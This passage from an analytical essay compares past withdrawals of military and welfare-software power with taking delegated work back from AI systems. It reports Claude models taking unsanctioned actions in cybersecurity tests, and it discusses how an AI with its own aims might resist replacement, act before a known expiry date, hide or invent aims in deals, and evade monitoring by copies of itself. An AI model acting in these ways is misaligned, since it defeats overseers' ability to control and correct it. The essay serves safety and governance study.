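| SyRI | About two years from the lawsuit | Decisive | Other ways of finding fraud | Yes |
| Robodebt | About three years from heavy public criticism | Decisive once a higher court was involved | Checks of payslips, which were slower | Yes |

The times are measured from different starting points, so the ranking is rough. Still, court cases were slow, and they mattered most where the agency wanted to keep its software. Where the people in charge wanted the software gone, as in Washington, the delay came from finding a replacement. The two uses of Claude are the most useful comparison because the product and the order were the same. The Treasury needed days and the Defense Department seven months, apparently because the military had built Claude into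 systems it couldn't switch off during a war.

None of the delays in taking decisions back from these systems arose because staff had forgotten how to do the work, but that may only be because the software was new. Robodebt lasted about four years and SyRI about six, and Claude had been in military use for two.

People could prove sooner that something was wrong when they had the relevant records. English schools still had the grades they had submitted, so on results day they knew which students had lost out. Australians who disputed a debt had to find payslips from years earlier, and they couldn't read the tribunal decisions in similar cases. The government eventually handed over more than 958,000 documents to an inquiry, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), but the inquiry was set up nearly three years after the scheme had stopped.

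An organisation also needs a record of where it uses the software. In 2026 the US health department told its staff to work out which of their tasks depended on Claude. The Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September to find and remove every Anthropic product in their systems, as TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports.

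## Which strategies carry over to functions handed to AI systems

When Australia, the Netherlands and England withdrew their software, it was clear which decision people wanted to take back from it. A society could also lose control through thousands of delegations, each too small for a court or a minister to notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

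### Losing control by small steps

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but that it may matter more that firms and governments need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so they have to keep many of them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, firms and states have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Chile's armed forces were in a similar position because of their copper money.

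People can lose control of functions handed to AI systems without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps close human oversight of its AI falls behind a competitor that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind other governments. People stop learning a skill once they expect AI to replace it, which makes the replacement more likely. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on political influence, which makes the state less able to slow them down.

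Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers are restrained partly by the possibility of a coup and by soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Automated security forces would weaken both. This argument is awkward for anyone who welcomed the reforms in Spain or Turkey, because all four governments wanted to end the threat of coups. But the governments still relied on soldiers' judgement, and in 2016 some Turkish soldiers used theirs to resist the coup plotters.

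Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In his view they depict "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and whether the state, the economy and culture could correct one another, and they answer that the same pressures act on all three. But he is right that organised resistance plays little part in their account.

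The withdrawals of the past decade support both sides. Students in England got their grades changed in four days, after the original grades hurt thousands of families on one morning. Robodebt, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients one at a time, lasted about four years. Most of the delegations that worry Kulveit and colleagues would be harder to notice than either, because many people would gain from each one.

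### Who would have to give the power back

In the military cases the counterparty was usually a general staff. With AI there are at least three possibilities.

An agency or supplier may gain from the delegation, as Australia's welfare department expected to gain from Robodebt. The people who work there have budgets and careers to protect, so they resemble military officers fairly closely. They can delay, withhold records or lobby, but they can't use armed force.

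An office may also depend on an AI system even when nobody defends the arrangement. Everyone there might be happy to take a decision back, but nobody can do the work any more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and without a single agent or defining event. The nearest military parallel is the shortage of civilian experts in Chile's defence ministry.

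The last possibility is that an AI system with aims of its own might resist losing power. Incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026 show that models can go beyond what people have allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models disobeyed, but they weren't resisting a loss of power, since they were trying to complete work that people had given them.

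In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by one Claude model was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) again concluded that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers worked only from that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

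This is the sceptic's explanation of the military reforms applied to AI. METR's reviewers think *p*, the chance in the acquiescence condition that resistance would succeed, is low mainly because the AI is weak, and they give much less credit to the strategy for controlling it. That weakness may not last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

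The table gives a rough judgement of how six strategies would work against each counterparty.

| Strategy | Agency or supplier that gains | Dependence nobody defends | AI system with its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating advice from command | Works if officials can refuse the advice | Weak, because staff approve what they can't check | Limits direct harm but not misleading advice |
| Controlling which model is installed | Strong | Replaces the supplier and leaves the dependence | Strong only if people choose and check the successor |
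| Rebuilding skill first | Necessary, but the agency may not pay for it | The main remedy | Necessary for doing without the system |
| Expiry dates | Strong | Useful only if people can do the work by then | Could give the system a deadline to act |
| Concessions | Fairly strong | Nobody to pay | Largely untested |
| Outside anchors | Useful if the outsider has real power | Can force an agency to plan | Works on the company, not the system |

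### Advice and command

Spain's 1984 law turned the joint chiefs of staff from commanders into advisers. Doing the same with AI systems, so that they recommend and an official decides, might not leave officials in control. Turkey's National Security Council also gave only advice, and the cabinet always followed it. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in automated states, where politicians would still pass the laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

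How often officials reject advice is a poor measure of whether they are making the decisions themselves, as it was for Portugal's Council of the Revolution and its promotions. If caseworkers overrule an AI system in 3% of cases, the system may be very good, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the cases. A better test is to have staff decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answers, and then compare the two.

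Separating advice from command helps against a supplier or an ambitious department because it leaves a named official who can refuse. It helps much less with dependence, since people who no longer understand the work have little basis for refusing. Taking away command still matters with an AI system that has its own aims, because a system that can only write recommendations can do less direct harm than one with access to the internet or a payment account, though it could still mislead whoever reads its advice. Britain's AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, which is a bit like Eanes making Portuguese councillors choose between their seats and their military commands.

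### Which model, and who may change it

Choosing the model is the closest equivalent to choosing generals. An agency needs to know which version it is using, approve updates before they take effect and be able to go back to an older version. If the supplier can change the model at will, its control is roughly equivalent to the control over appointments that Turkey's high command kept after 2004. The Pentagon was in a stronger position with Claude, because Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model running on military systems, but the Pentagon still took seven months to stop using it.

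The rules for changing models should outlast the people who write them, as Narcís Serra's law on Spain's commanders did. An agency that relies on one friendly engineer at its supplier is in a similar position to Thaksin in Thailand, whose personal appointments did not last. A contractual right to test and reject each update is closer to Serra's law, and that right is more credible if the agency has a second supplier.

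None of this ends dependence on AI systems. When the Pentagon moved work away from Claude, it still relied on other companies' models. Control over the model matters most if AI systems help to build their successors, much as generals who control promotions choose theirs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. The significance of the figure depends largely on what "leads" means, since an AI system that runs an experiment has less influence over its successor than one that chooses the training data.

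### An invented agency with 15 staff

In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 cases a month, and AI decides all of them. The agency still has 15 staff who can each decide 100 cases a month, so they could handle 1,500, or 15%. The agency would need 100 staff to decide every case without AI. It can train five more a month, so training the other 85 would take 17 months.

Suppose the minister switches the AI off immediately. In the first month, 8,500 cases go undecided. This monthly shortfall shrinks by 500 each month as new staff arrive, but by the end of month 17 the backlog has reached 76,500 cases, more than seven months' work. If the agency keeps training staff at the same rate, it doesn't clear the backlog until month 35, when it has 185 staff and needs only 100 of them from then on. The minister would probably have switched the AI back on long before that.

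Parliament could instead begin by requiring a human signature on every decision. If staff work 150 hours a month, someone who decides 100 cases a month can spend an hour and a half on each. If 15 people have to sign 10,000 decisions a month, they have thirteen and a half minutes for each. That may be enough time to spot a wrong date of birth, but it is hardly enough to decide whether a family should lose its benefits. The requirement would then resemble Turkey's 2001 constitutional amendment, which changed little in practice.

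It makes more sense to train people while the AI keeps working, and to move 500 cases a month to them as they become ready. The agency should start with cases where an error does the most damage or a delay is dangerous. If a quarter of its cases can't wait, it needs 25 staff to decide them. It would have those staff after two months, long before it reached full capacity. The 15 experienced staff could not spend all their time on cases at the start, because they would also have to teach the newcomers.

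Before any of this, the agency should take two easy steps. It should get control over which model is installed and keep records of what the model decides and on what evidence. Otherwise the model might change while staff are still being trained, or staff might take over cases without being able to tell how they were decided. A law that gives people the final decision can pass early, as long as it takes effect in stages as enough staff are trained.

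The 17-month estimate assumes that no staff leave and the number of cases doesn't grow. If two staff leave every month, the agency gains only three a month and needs 29 months. If the number of cases grows by 500 a month, perhaps because applicants use AI to write their claims, the staff never catch up even if nobody leaves. A department that wants to keep its AI could stretch the plan to 43 months without openly refusing it, by training two people a month instead of five. Whoever wants the decision back therefore needs control of the training budget, or at least monthly figures on how many staff are ready.

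Cost is the main argument against the full plan. The agency would pay 85 more salaries for work that software already does, possibly better. A ministry might reasonably settle for 25 or 40 trained people and accept slow service in an emergency. It should then admit that it can't withdraw the AI altogether, because its supplier will work that out before the next contract.

Training new staff has another weakness if the AI system has aims of its own. They would naturally learn from past cases, which the AI decided. If those decisions were subtly wrong, the agency could spend 17 months teaching them to make the same mistakes.

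### Dates on which a delegation ends

Portugal's second pact set the date when opponents of the Council of the Revolution could first try to abolish it. Lawmakers could go further with AI by making an agency's authority to use it for a decision expire on a set date, so that supporters would have to win a vote to renew that authority. Chile's copper law had no end date, so its opponents had to win a vote to repeal it.

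This should work well against a supplier or department that gains from delay, because delay now hurts it. Where the problem is dependence, the date has to allow enough time to train staff. If authority in the example lapsed after 12 months, the agency would have 75 staff, and parliament would have to choose between renewing it and leaving 2,500 cases a month undecided. Parliament would almost certainly renew, and probably with less thought the next time. In Portugal the wait was useful because Eanes used it to separate the Council from its troops.

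Letting an AI system know when it will be replaced could be dangerous if it wants to keep its position, because it would have a reason to act before then. Myanmar's commander-in-chief was within months of retirement when he seized power. It is probably safer to remove the system's access to other systems before announcing the date.

### Concessions and deals with AI systems

Concessions to people carry over fairly easily. An agency can guarantee jobs to the staff who run its software, much as Spain let surplus officers keep their pay, or it can pay a supplier to help with the handover. Payments are safest when they expire automatically and don't strengthen the recipient. A long exclusive contract is riskier because it keeps the payments going and strengthens the supplier. If an agency depends on a system that nobody is defending, there is nobody to pay, though users who have grown attached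 to it may want some reassurance.

Several researchers have proposed making deals with AI systems. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a system that has aims its developers didn't intend but is still too weak to take over. Its position may worsen with time, because the developer will replace it with a model that may not share its aims. People could offer to pay it, now or later, for revealing its aims or helping to make its successors safe. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and bring claims in court. They argue that without such rights humans and AI systems may each have reason to attack first, whereas trade under these rights would give both something to lose.

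In the acquiescence condition, a deal raises *S*, what the system keeps if it accepts control. Similar deals helped reconcile some officers to reform. But when the deal is with an AI system, neither side has much reason to believe the other.

A developer controls almost everything a model reads, so the model can't easily distinguish a real offer from a test. Developers also make mistakes about what is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected Claude to the real internet. A model trained on reports of such incidents could reasonably doubt a developer's later promises.

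A developer that rewards an AI system for disclosing unwelcome aims has trouble checking whether the disclosure is true and complete. The system might reveal one such aim and hide another, or invent one to get the reward.

Enforcement is just as hard. Under present law an AI system can't sue a company for breaking a promise, and the next chief executive may not feel bound by it. Companies change even their public commitments. Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's decision to abandon its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, which may be true, but that wouldn't reassure a counterparty relying on the company's promises.

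No court could enforce Portugal's pacts either. They lasted as long as each side could hurt the other. Eanes gave up command of the armed forces as he had promised, and the Socialists then agreed to weaken his office. An AI system that reveals its aims as part of a deal is in a similar position, since the developer then has what it wanted and less reason to keep its side.

The payment itself could also raise *p*, because money buys computing power and human help. A promise to store a model instead of deleting it seems safer, because a stored model can't do anything, but nobody knows whether a system with aims of its own would value that. For now, a developer could build some credibility by making small promises to models and letting outsiders confirm that it kept them. This would help only if later models could trust the record.

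### Evaluators and laws as outside anchors

The EU influenced Turkey through yearly reports, backed by an offer of membership that most officers wanted. AI companies have recently accepted something similar to the reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools, an arrangement that Anthropic compared to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

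In November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows both the value and the limits of this access. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had the right to disclose them. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early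 warning threshold. METR probably would not have published that finding if its role were only for show.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed such ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Anthropic published its terms a month after the essay appeared, and giving up the veto answers part of the objection. But METR can't punish anyone, whereas bank inspectors work for a state that can punish a bank. METR has also never had anything to offer comparable to EU membership, and Turkey's reforms slowed when even the EU had little left to offer. METR can embarrass a company, which matters to one that sells itself as careful.

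In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an earlier incident, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can judge for themselves. The redactions in November are a poor start by that standard. It also helps if evaluators can compare companies, as they began to do in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

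The EU's AI Act is a constraint that an agency can't cancel. Suppliers of high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare and hiring, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The main duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

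The delay gives agencies time to prepare, but also time to become more dependent on AI. If the invented agency began training in December 2026, it would have 75 staff when the earlier duties took effect, enough for three-quarters of its cases. The Act doesn't require that much, and a few competent overseers might satisfy it even if the agency couldn't run for a week without its AI. The Act also doesn't cover military uses.

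Evaluators and laws put pressure on companies and agencies. Turkey's generals cooperated partly because they wanted EU membership themselves, but an AI system with aims of its own may not care whether its developer gets a good review or pays a fine.

### The case against the comparison

The four governments succeeded largely by treating officers differently from one another, as when Eanes separated the radicals from their troops. Copies of one AI model aren't divided by generation, rival services or old quarrels. If one copy has a reason to resist, thousands of others may have the same reason at the same moment, without the secret negotiations that expose plotters.

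A government can't easily use copies of the same AI model to monitor each other either. When Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work for unauthorised internet access, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's own review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. With so many records to check, there may be no practical alternative, but it is a little like asking a general staff to investigate itself. Using another company's model would help, unless both models had learned the same faults from similar training.

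Officers' careers influenced whether they accepted civilian control almost as much as their military strength did. They had pensions, families and reputations to protect, and a failed coup could put them in prison for thirty years. The acquiescence condition assumes that those giving up power have something to lose by resisting and something to keep by complying. Nobody yet knows what an AI system has to lose or keep. Deletion might be a terrible punishment or mean nothing to it, and a copy may survive elsewhere in any case.

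Speed may be the worst problem. Serra spent five years getting the services' headquarters to apply one law. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk from AI even over a period of months. In the invented agency, a developer might replace the model several times in 17 months, so officials could finish a careful plan after the system it covers has been replaced. If the AI lets the agency take on 100,000 cases a month, handling them without it would require 985 more staff, which would take more than sixteen years at five a month.

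These arguments are strong against applying the military cases to an AI system with aims of its own. They have much less force where a department or supplier resists, since its managers do have careers and rivals. People can already learn most of the advice about model updates and second suppliers from ordinary government contracts. The military cases add more on how long authority on paper can coexist with dependence in practice, as it did for years in Chile and Turkey.

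Some differences also favour the people taking power back. An agency can store everything its AI system writes, whereas Spain can't reread the calls made from inside its parliament during the 1981 coup attempt. The agency can also rerun an old version of the system and ask it the same question a thousand times, which a minister couldn't do with a general. But someone still has to search the right records. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents, and a fourth turned up among records that the search had missed.
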